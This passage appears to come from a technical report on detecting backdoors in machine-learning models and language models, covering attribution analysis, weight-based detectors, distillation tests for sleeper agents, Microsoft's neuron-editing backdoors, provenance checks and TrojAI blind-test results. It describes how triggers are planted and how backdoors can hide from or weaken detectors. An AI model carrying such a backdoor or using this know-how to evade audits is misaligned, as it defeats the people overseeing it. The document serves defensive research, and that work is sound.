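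The trigger was an unusual value for "time to live", which limits how many steps a packet of data can take through a network. The highest value recorded for each connection was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data and labelled those records harmless. The resulting model was more than 99% accurate on clean data but identified only 5% of malicious records with the trigger.

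For each record $i$, the method calculates how much feature $j$ contributed:

$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is the gradient of the network's raw output with respect to it. The network is built from ReLUs, so for any one record its raw output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight. The method groups records with similar contributions, then looks for the features that differ most between each group and the largest group.

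Among the records that the model classified as harmless, this produced two main groups. The smaller group contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66, while the larger contained only three with that value. Time to live was also the feature that differed most between the groups. Activation clustering might have found the same records, but it wouldn't have identified the feature.

The method was less precise when the trigger combined two features, the highest and lowest time to live. Of the 3,573 triggered records, 430 (12%) ended up in the larger group. Høyheim and colleagues also found the two features' contributions less distinctive, and suggest that the method may be weaker against triggers with several features.

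Shapley values have a similar weakness. Suppose six ordinary feature values raise a loan score by 0.60, but only if all six are present. Each gets an equal share of the credit, or 0.10. None of these shares would look unusual next to the credit typically given to income, and a reviewer might see six reasonable grounds for approval.

The network-traffic test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the trigger values never occurred in the clean data and a simple check of each column's range would have revealed them. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and used a single dataset of simulated attacks. Their method only works on data that contains the trigger. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a strong natural correlation, so an analyst still has to decide whether time to live is a sensible reason to call traffic harmless.

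The contributions did help the researchers repair the model. They removed the suspicious feature's connections that the triggered records often used. Accuracy on malicious records with the trigger rose from 5% to 91%, and accuracy on those without it barely changed.

### Checking an explanation

A dishonest developer can also make explanations misleading, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). A validator should therefore calculate attributions independently, using more than one method, instead of relying on the developer's report.

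The most direct way to check a suspected trigger is to edit the application and run it again. If the bank replaces the 437 with other digits, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.20, and that result doesn't depend on any explanation being right. If the trigger might be a combination of values, the bank should change them together as well as one at a time.

When a validator already suspects a particular signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining the model's decisions on inputs that contain it, to see what contributed to the class the signal is supposed to produce. The bank's validator would therefore choose applications with the suspicious ending and examine what pushed them towards approval.

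The bank could also train a simple classifier on its own past loans, then look first at the applications where the two models' attributions differ most. Models without backdoors can also differ, especially if they were trained on different data, so the bank would still need to edit those applications to find out whether the suspect feature changes the decision.

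## Inspecting weights and comparing them with a trusted copy

In weight analysis, a validator searches a model's stored parameters for signs of a backdoor without running the model. This doesn't require finding an input that contains the trigger, because the weights that implement a backdoor are always in the file. They are hard to recognise among millions or billions of ordinary weights, so the validator usually needs something to compare them with, ideally the original file.

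### Statistics of the weights

A model stores its weights in tensors, which are blocks of numbers. One tensor might hold all the weights that connect one layer to the next. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI competitions, describe several methods that begin by summarising each tensor in a few statistics, such as its largest value, its average and its spread. The Frobenius norm measures a tensor's overall size:

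$$\|A\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2}$$

Other statistics describe the spectrum of a weight matrix. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, are the amounts of stretch, and the stable rank shows how evenly the matrix spreads them:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If a backdoor added a strong response in one direction, raising one of those values to 3, the stable rank would fall to 12/9, or about 1.3.

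*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average norm of a model's weights was no better than chance at detecting backdoors in image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger, but their average norms overlapped heavily with those of clean models. When the researchers gave a learning algorithm the norm of each tensor separately, it classified 64% of new models correctly, so the norms did contain some information about the backdoors, in a pattern that nobody had predicted. For this reason, most weight detectors learn what to look for from examples of clean and backdoored models.

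### A linear classifier for models

Huster and colleagues' own detector works on individual weights instead of summaries. Its input is a set of models with the same architecture, each labelled clean or backdoored. It learns how much each weight should count towards a verdict:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot T+b)}}$$

Here $T$ is the list of a model's weights, $w$ and $b$ are what the detector learns, and $\hat y$ is the estimated probability that the model has a backdoor.

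A model may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the detector has at most a few hundred models to learn from. If it used every weight, it would find countless patterns that were only coincidences. The researchers therefore narrow the weights down first:

1. If all the models started from the same public model, they subtract that model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed. They also divide each tensor by its standard deviation to put the tensors on a common scale.
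2. They train a small classifier on each tensor alone and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in data held back for checking.
3. They score every remaining weight $k$ by $|\text{AUC}_k-0.5|$, which is high if that weight tends to be either larger or smaller in backdoored models, and keep the top 1,000.
4. They fit the final detector to those 1,000 weights.

The table shows this detector's AUC in several TrojAI rounds next to that of a detector described by Reese and colleagues, which learns from statistics and spectra.

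| Round | Models' task | Individual weights | Statistics and spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detecting objects in images | 0.96 | |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | |
| 12 | Detecting malware | | 0.99 |
| 13 | Detecting objects in images | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Navigating a simulated world | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Navigating a simulated world | 0.89 | 0.95 |
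| 17 | Detecting malware | | 0.99 |
| 18 | Detecting malware | | 0.72 |

In round 13, the test models had different triggers and training data from the models competitors could learn from. Huster and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing, and only a form of trigger inversion scored above 0.8.

### Sorting the neurons

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Suppose three neurons in one network have incoming weights of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and the neurons in the same positions in another have 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. If each neuron's outgoing weights have moved with it, the networks are equivalent, but a detector that compares the weights position by position will find three differences. Training from a random start is as likely to produce one order as another.

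Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values in each tensor. The sorted weights of both networks are then −0.4, 0.2, 0.9. Sorting loses the information about which weight belongs to which neuron but keeps every value.

The effect of sorting depended on the models' starting weights. For digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, and for traffic-sign classifiers trained the same way, it raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For two kinds of image model that had all started from a shared public model, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81. Those models' neurons were probably already in roughly the same order, so sorting discarded useful information. The bank's loan classifier would most likely start from random weights, so sorting is a sensible choice there.

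Sorting also helped the detector recognise triggers it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it on clothing classifiers backdoored with a checkerboard pattern and tested it on others backdoored with a faint watermark, then swapped the two triggers. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, but mostly no better than chance without it.

### The need for other models

Training these detectors usually takes about 50 models of the same architecture, according to Huster and colleagues. TrojAI's ninth round provided 210 models across nine combinations of task and architecture, or only about 23 for each, and many of the resulting detectors did poorly. When the researchers added more models, the average AUC rose to 0.77.

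The bank could train 25 clean and 25 backdoored loan classifiers in an afternoon, though it would have to guess how a dishonest supplier might have inserted a backdoor. This approach is impractical for large language models, because checking one would require training 50 others.

Reese and colleagues also report that detection gets harder as models grow. They think larger models have more room to hide a backdoor. Suppose the trigger has to raise the score for "approve" by 6, and every weight involved multiplies an activation of 1. If the change is spread over only four weights, each must rise by 1.5, but if it is spread over 10,000, each needs to rise by only 0.0006. If weights typically differ by 0.02 between honest training runs, a validator would easily notice a change of 1.5 but not one of 0.0006. Even together, the 10,000 small changes have a norm only 3% as large as the ordinary variation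 in those weights.

Backdoors also seem easier to detect when the task uses more of the model's capacity. In a large network trained on a simple task, many weights contribute little, so changing them barely affects normal behaviour. In the ninth round, backdoors in question-answering models were easier to detect in two smaller architectures than in the larger RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make backdoors more conspicuous by using models no larger than the task requires.

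Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on model size is partly confounded. Larger models produce more statistics, so the detector needs more examples to avoid learning coincidences, and architectures of different sizes also differ in other ways.

Adapters are a more promising target because they are small. An adapter also contains only the change to a model, so the validator doesn't have to separate the change from everything the model already knew. The change to one weight matrix is the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measures its size as

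$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Simple norms like this one, which failed on whole image classifiers, separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in the researchers' own collection. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using the spectra of the changes. It leaves attackers who know about the detector to future work.

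A weight detector also gives only a probability, not a trigger that the bank could test or show to the supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a fast first screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds.

### Looking for an outlier in one model

One test in Reese and colleagues' report can work on a single classifier. Like HTell, it relies on a backdoor distorting the last layer in favour of the target label. In most common architectures, the activations that reach this layer are never negative, so the distortion tends to appear as a build-up of positive weights in the target label's row of the weight matrix.

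The validator adds up each row and checks whether one total stands out, using Dixon's Q test for small samples:

$$Q=\frac{\text{gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour}}{\text{range of all the values}}$$

Suppose nine of ten labels have totals between 0.7 and 1.4, and the tenth has 4.2. Then $Q=2.8/3.5=0.8$, well above 0.47, the usual 5% threshold for ten values. Like Neural Cleanse's outlier test, this one doesn't work on the bank's classifier, which has only two labels. Natural variation between rows also differs between architectures, so the threshold is more reliable if the validator can use other models to set it.

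### Comparing a model with its students

If no suitable collection of models exists, a validator can make a comparison model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, here the suspect model. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) used distillation to clean image classifiers. Ordinary images don't trigger the teacher's backdoor, so a student trained only on the teacher's outputs for those images learns the normal behaviour but mostly doesn't learn the backdoor.

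The same gap can reveal a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. They then give both models a wide variety of new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

$$r(x)=\left\|h_{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_{\text{student}}(x)\right\|$$

A large value means that the suspect is doing something on prompt $x$ that the student never had a chance to learn.

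The post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* describes training a student model on about 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The researchers test it on more than 500 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme, and express each group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless groups.

One of their models quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they scored 6.1. The researchers attribute this to the model having to work out that these prompts are near misses, which the student never learned to do. A validator could therefore find prompts similar to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7, which is weaker evidence because one or two groups in 500 would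 score that high by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

The method also complements Microsoft's trigger scanner. The researchers had the same model generate 512 user messages. Only one was about Harry Potter, an ordinary question that wouldn't have set off the backdoor, and their test ranked it second out of the 512.

Some triggers have no closely related prompts. Two Llama models had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained an arbitrary string. The method couldn't recover the string, but requests about explosives, weapons and cyberattacks scored between 4 and 6, so a validator could at least see where the model had changed. On a model without a backdoor, the researchers found mostly noise and no clear theme, although prompts about Steve Jobs scored highly in one of two runs.

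The researchers have tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they used a reference from a different model family, scores for prompts containing a trigger fell from about 7 to 10 down to 3 or 4. As one reader commented on the post, a reference that shares the hidden behaviour would be worse still, because the behaviour would cancel out in the comparison. The researchers also tried training a backdoor to avoid the test, but only one. Its warning signs weakened, but it began to miss its trigger or go off without it.

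A student can also inherit the backdoor if its training prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), students trained on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which had the trigger, learned to respond to it. They didn't always copy the backdoor exactly. Students of Gemma teachers reacted only when the trigger came at the end of an instruction, although their teachers reacted to it anywhere. A validator who builds a student from the supplier's training data therefore risks copying the backdoor into the model meant to expose it.

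Distillation may also make hidden behaviour easier to detect by questioning a model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used 14 models in which researchers had planted hidden quirks. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the models' answers disclosed their quirks 4%, 7% or 22% of the time on average, compared with 16%, 40% or 65% for the students distilled from them. The students' figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers took each student's highest rate from several points in its training. The quirks also needn't depend on a trigger, so the result may not apply to backdoors.

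### Microsoft's November 2026 research

In *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten neurons in a language model can plant a backdoor that standard evaluations miss. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model but must be able to alter its stored weights. The danger is greatest for agents, because the backdoor can make the model produce a command that the agent then runs. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

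Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot these edits. To measure how well, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They gave each checkpoint to GPT-6 Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions of up to two hours, without the original weights or any hint of where to look. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, and then had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined.

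The researchers also built a detector from five measurements of one layer, such as whether any neuron's weights were unusually large or small compared with those of its neighbours. They based two of the measurements on how the AI auditors had recognised edits, and the other three on their own knowledge of how they had made the edits. They trained the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

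| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Detector, two measurements from AI audits | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Detector, three measurements from knowledge of the edits | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Detector, all five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The best-known result, detecting 91.4% of edited checkpoints at a false-positive rate of 9.7%, therefore came from a small statistical detector that AI agents helped design, not from agents auditing each model themselves. When an agent raised an alarm, it was usually right, but the absence of an alarm was much weaker evidence that a model was clean. Astra never called a model clean and gave no decision on 99% of the clean ones, while Opus called 41% of the edited models clean.

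The detector was tested on 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints, and it wrongly flagged three of the clean ones. With so few examples, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The test also favoured the detector, which had learned from the same kind of edit, made to the same three base models. Zeng and colleagues say it still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

### Comparing a model with the original

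All of these methods try to work without the original weights. In a statement that Pogorelec quotes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told the company's readers that reliable detection requires those weights. If a validator has the exact file that the developer released, and the copy in use is supposed to be identical, comparing the two is trivial. Any difference shows that somebody changed the model or that the file was damaged.

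More often, the model is supposed to be different, because somebody has fine-tuned it. The validator can then subtract the weights of the declared base model and look at how the changes are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the edits that Microsoft studied make large changes to a few neurons. For each neuron $j$, let $\Delta_j$ be the change in its weights. The share of the total change that falls on the ten most altered neurons is

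$$\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{top }10}\|\Delta_j\|^2}{\sum_{j}\|\Delta_j\|^2}$$

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and fine-tuning changes each by 0.1. The ten largest changes then account for 0.1% of the total squared change. If somebody has also changed seven neurons by 5 each, the ten largest account for about 64%, even though fine-tuning has changed every neuron. Microsoft recommends making this kind of comparison before deployment and after every update, and limiting what an agent is allowed to do.

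A concentrated change is a reason to investigate, but a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data may change the weights as broadly as honest fine-tuning does. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* therefore looks at the direction of the changes. It calculates the singular values of the difference between the two sets of weights and finds that the strongest directions correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. By watching for activations that line up with those directions, its method could detect almost every use of a backdoor while the model was running.

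The validator also needs to know how honest fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* flags a model if its weight changes score higher than those of every clean model in a comparison group. It detected every backdoor tested, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models. Those two had been through the same kind of training at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so a validator would have mistaken a different setting for tampering. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all the backdoored models.

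Sometimes the supplier trained the model from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a consumer-protection authority that supplies the training data and knows the supplier's training procedure. The authority uses them to train several models of its own, because even without a backdoor, two training runs produce different models. It then measures how far the supplier's model is from its own on a set of test inputs. The bank could do this if it provided the loan data and the company disclosed its procedure, but it would then have its own models and could use one of those instead.

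### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Comparing weights is only useful if the trusted copy is the one the developer released. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, helps to establish this. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and with a good hash function it is infeasible to find another file with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one the developer published, the file is the one the developer released. But an attacker who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

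A developer can digitally sign the hash of a model file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the developer was the only one with access to the key, or that nobody had altered the model before it was signed.

A provenance record describes where a model came from, which earlier versions it is based on and how it was fine-tuned. The developer can also sign this record. Zeng and colleagues mention two existing systems: AIBOM, a list of a model's components, and C2PA, a standard first used to authenticate photographs and other media. The validator can use the record to identify which base model to compare with. This is particularly useful when a company has converted a model to a smaller number format, since the conversion can alter nearly every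 weight, so the original hash will no longer match.

None of these tools shows that the original was clean. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance establishes who signed a file and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe". A dishonest supplier can put a valid signature on a backdoored loan classifier, and an honest developer can unknowingly do the same if the training data contained 250 poisoned documents.

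A matching hash rules out tampering between the signing and the check, which Microsoft's research suggests is easy. It also shows that a validator's earlier findings about the model apply to the copy the bank is about to install. The bank has to keep checking the hash after installation, because somebody with access to its servers could still change the weights.

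## How detection methods do in blind tests

Validators choosing among detection methods must rely mostly on the developers' own results, which tend to overstate how well the methods work. The developers pick the attacks, train the backdoored models and set the detector's threshold, often on models much like the ones they test. The results can be misleading even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a detector on the same 50 models and publishes the best result. If each version's true accuracy is 80% and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average.

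In a blind test, someone other than the competing teams trains the models, keeps secret which ones have backdoors, and runs every team's detector on the same set. The largest such test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, the US government programme discussed earlier.

### How TrojAI worked

The intelligence research agency IARPA announced its TrojAI program in February 2019, started it the next year and published the final report in January 2026. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers built sets containing 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The models' tasks included classifying images, processing text, detecting malware and navigating simulated worlds.

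Most rounds had three sets of models. The organisers published the labelled training set so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test set secret, but teams could submit a new detector for testing roughly every 12 hours. A team that submits often enough can use its scores to fit its detector to the hidden test set, so a second hidden set, the holdout, served as a check. Later rounds released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

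Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. The standards agency NIST ran the containers on its own machines, cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams, because people could then have examined them by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop detectors that worked automatically.

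The organisers also had to make sure that "clean" and "backdoored" were meaningful labels. A badly trained clean model makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so they selected accurate models and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples. They usually rejected backdoored models whose triggers didn't work reliably.

### Cross-entropy and AUC

Early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each of $N$ models, the detector gives a probability $p_i$ that the model has a backdoor. If $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the score is

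$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes are expensive. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor costs 2.3, and giving it 99.9% costs 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection.

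The programme later made AUC (area under the ROC curve) its main measure. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. A detector that gives every backdoored model a 51% probability of having a backdoor and every clean one 49% has a perfect AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by giving every model 50%.

The two measures can rank real detectors differently too. *Cassandra* (2020) reproduces the leaderboard for a preliminary round in June 2020, when its own detector led with an AUC of 0.98 and a cross-entropy of 0.16. Another team had two entries. One had an AUC of 0.9575 and a cross-entropy of 0.315, while the other had a slightly worse AUC of 0.9563 but a better cross-entropy of 0.288.

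A high AUC is less useful to the bank than it looks. The bank has to judge one loan classifier rather than rank several, so it needs a threshold, which AUC doesn't provide.

### Results by kind of model

To study what made backdoors hard to find, the organisers chose detectors that could analyse at least half the models and had an AUC above 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. The table shows how many teams had such a detector in selected rounds.

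| Round | Models' task | Hidden test models | Successful teams | Average AUC of their successful detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 2 | 0.90 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 6 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects in images | 144 | 10 | 0.91 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects in images | 185 | 1 | 0.90 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | 2 | 0.90 |
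| January 2022 | Summarising text | 420 | 4 | 0.88 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 240 | 3 | 0.94 |
| December 2022 | Detecting malicious PDFs | 120 | 10 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | 5 | 0.95 |
| August 2024 | Classifying Windows malware | 462 | 0 | (best five detectors: 0.72) |
| August 2023 | Navigating a simulated world | 296 | 5 | 0.99 |
| October 2024 | Following instructions (language models) | 136 | 0 | (all below 0.60) |

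The averages leave out every detector that failed, so the number of successful teams better indicates how hard a round was. The Android round is probably the most relevant to the bank. Its models were small networks that classified apps from listed features, such as the permissions an app requests, and the triggers were changes to those features. Five teams did well, though they had 120 labelled models to learn from.

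Detection results were most uneven for language models. In April 2024, four teams had a perfect AUC, but the hidden set contained only 12 models, whose backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. Six months later, no detector reached an AUC of 0.60 on a larger set. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

A good average can also hide poor accuracy on particular kinds of trigger. In the round on finding names, successful detectors were right about only 47% of the models with one kind of single-word trigger, compared with 90% of the other models. In the summarising round, accuracy fell from 86% to 32% for one kind of phrase trigger.

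Accuracy was also lower for image classifiers with few classes. In September 2022, it was 76% for those with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for the rest. Training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data affected accuracy in many rounds, while the choice of a familiar architecture often had little effect.

### Overfitting and transfer

In the February 2021 round, the organisers compared each detector's scores on the public and hidden models. One team's early entries did very well on the public models and badly on both hidden sets. Its next entry did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. Without the hidden models, the earlier entries would have looked like the better detectors.

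Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams don't seem to have exploited the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly. But the same people built both sets, so a detector can do equally well on both while relying on quirks specific to that round.

To test whether detectors worked on models from other rounds, the organisers ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models. A leading team's detectors for August 2020 worked a little on the models from December 2020 and poorly on those from February 2021. The same team's detectors for February 2021 did better on earlier rounds, and some worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. The team had seen three rounds of models by then, which probably helped, but the result doesn't show that its detectors would work on a fourth.

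Transferring a method between domains was even harder. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. A strong result on traffic signs is therefore weak evidence that a detector with the same name will work on a loan classifier.

### Which methods did best

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis was faster but became less effective on large, complex models.

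The competition's design may have affected this ranking. The organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, which gave clean models very different weights and made weight analysis harder. Many models that companies download are fine-tuned copies of a public model, and weight analysis has an advantage on those. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the organisers also fine-tuned public models for the object-detection and large-language-model rounds.

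For two of the earlier rounds, the organisers fed the scores of several detectors into a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Forests that used detectors from every eligible team did better than forests restricted to one team's detectors, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes. The gain was less dependable on the holdout models, so a bank that combined detectors would still need fresh models to test the combination.

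The tests also excluded unreliable backdoors, although an attacker may accept a trigger that works half the time if it can be tried repeatedly. The organisers later tested the detectors on models they had rejected for this reason. In the August 2023 question-answering round, accepted backdoors had to score above 0.75 on a measure of success, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Even so, the median drop in the detectors' AUC was less than 0.05.

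Weaker backdoors reduced detectors' accuracy much more for the April 2024 language models. The organisers took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on 12 rejected backdoored models, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely between detectors, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the detectors clearly couldn't match their perfect scores on every backdoor of the same general kind.

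Even the largest models in TrojAI are small by current standards. Reese and colleagues say the programme covered some areas only partly or not at all, including reasoning models, agents and models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The organisers also tested whether linear probes could detect an active backdoor in 40 of the language models trained for the April 2024 round. They trained each probe on prompts with and without the trigger. In one version of the test, they added the trigger's last word to the clean prompts so that the probe could not rely on that word alone.

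Probes had an average AUC of 0.94 and a median of 0.99 at the best layer for each backdoor. Their performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.87 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

Training such a probe requires prompts that contain the trigger, so it wouldn't help a validator who is still looking for the trigger. The maximum score over all layers also slightly overstates the probe's performance, because the organisers chose the best layer after seeing the scores.

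Sparse autoencoders did less well in a test on one clean question-answering model and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the model's 12 layers, using no information about the backdoor. They then examined features active on neutral words, such as "2024", in passages with the trigger, without it, or with the harmless word "talkative".

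If a feature represented the backdoor, the true trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The models differed in several layers, but the differences were just as large on harmless passages, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. They suggest using knowledge of the backdoor to guide the autoencoder's training, which would again require the validator to know what to look for.

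### Trying to remove the backdoors

In its final year, TrojAI also ran rounds on removing backdoors. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the reduction in attack success by the share of normal accuracy that survives:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

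If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on the fraction of accuracy retained.

Removing the backdoors from the October 2024 language models was difficult. The top entry on the leaderboard had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. The entry that weakened them most left attack success at about 40%, but it also reduced the models' score to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

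Even 0.52 is only about 0.09 above what a method would have scored by leaving every model unchanged. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so such a method would have scored 1 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average of about 0.43.

Some methods did better in other tests, but Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, so a developer who has treated a model can't be certain it's gone.

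### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. The organisers took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The highest count was 36 of 252, in a March 2021 round on judging sentiment in text.

Natural backdoors are one possible cause, since a detector may find a working trigger that nobody planted. Half of the 36 models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. Those reviews may contain misleading patterns that the models picked up, or the detectors may have been worse at judging models trained on them. The organisers couldn't tell which explanation was right. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger training against adversarial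 examples than other clean models.

The organisers looked for natural backdoors in the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. They searched for small patches that, like the planted triggers, would change a classifier's answer when placed on a sign. In some backdoored models, they found the planted trigger itself. None of the other patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The organisers concluded that natural backdoors had probably not distorted the scores in that round.

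But the chosen round was unusually favourable, since at least half of the detectors misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. The result is weak evidence about the March 2021 round or the second round, in which EX-RAY's developers found many natural triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that such weaknesses often caused false positives across the programme.

### What an alarm is worth

TrojAI's hidden sets were about half backdoored. In ordinary use, backdoors may be much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. If a share $\pi$ of models have backdoors, and a detector catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

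$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test set that is half backdoored, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, testing 1,000 models will produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

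The calculation depends heavily on the starting estimate of how common backdoors are, and nobody knows the true rate. If the bank had reason to think one in 20 of a particular supplier's models had a backdoor, an alarm from the same detector would be right almost half the time. If the starting estimate is one in 1,000, a result with no alarm lowers the probability of a backdoor to about one in 9,500.

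If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good would take more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The March 2021 test set had 252 clean models, so even a detector with a perfect result on them could have had a false-positive rate as high as 1.2%.

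The bank could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 24% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. But TrojAI found clean models that half the detectors wrongly flagged, so the mistakes aren't independent, and the real figure could be much lower. A candidate trigger is more useful than a second detector's result, because the bank can test it directly.

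### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, people investigate a single model without knowing what its developers have hidden in it. They have to identify the hidden behaviour, while a TrojAI detector only has to estimate whether there is one.

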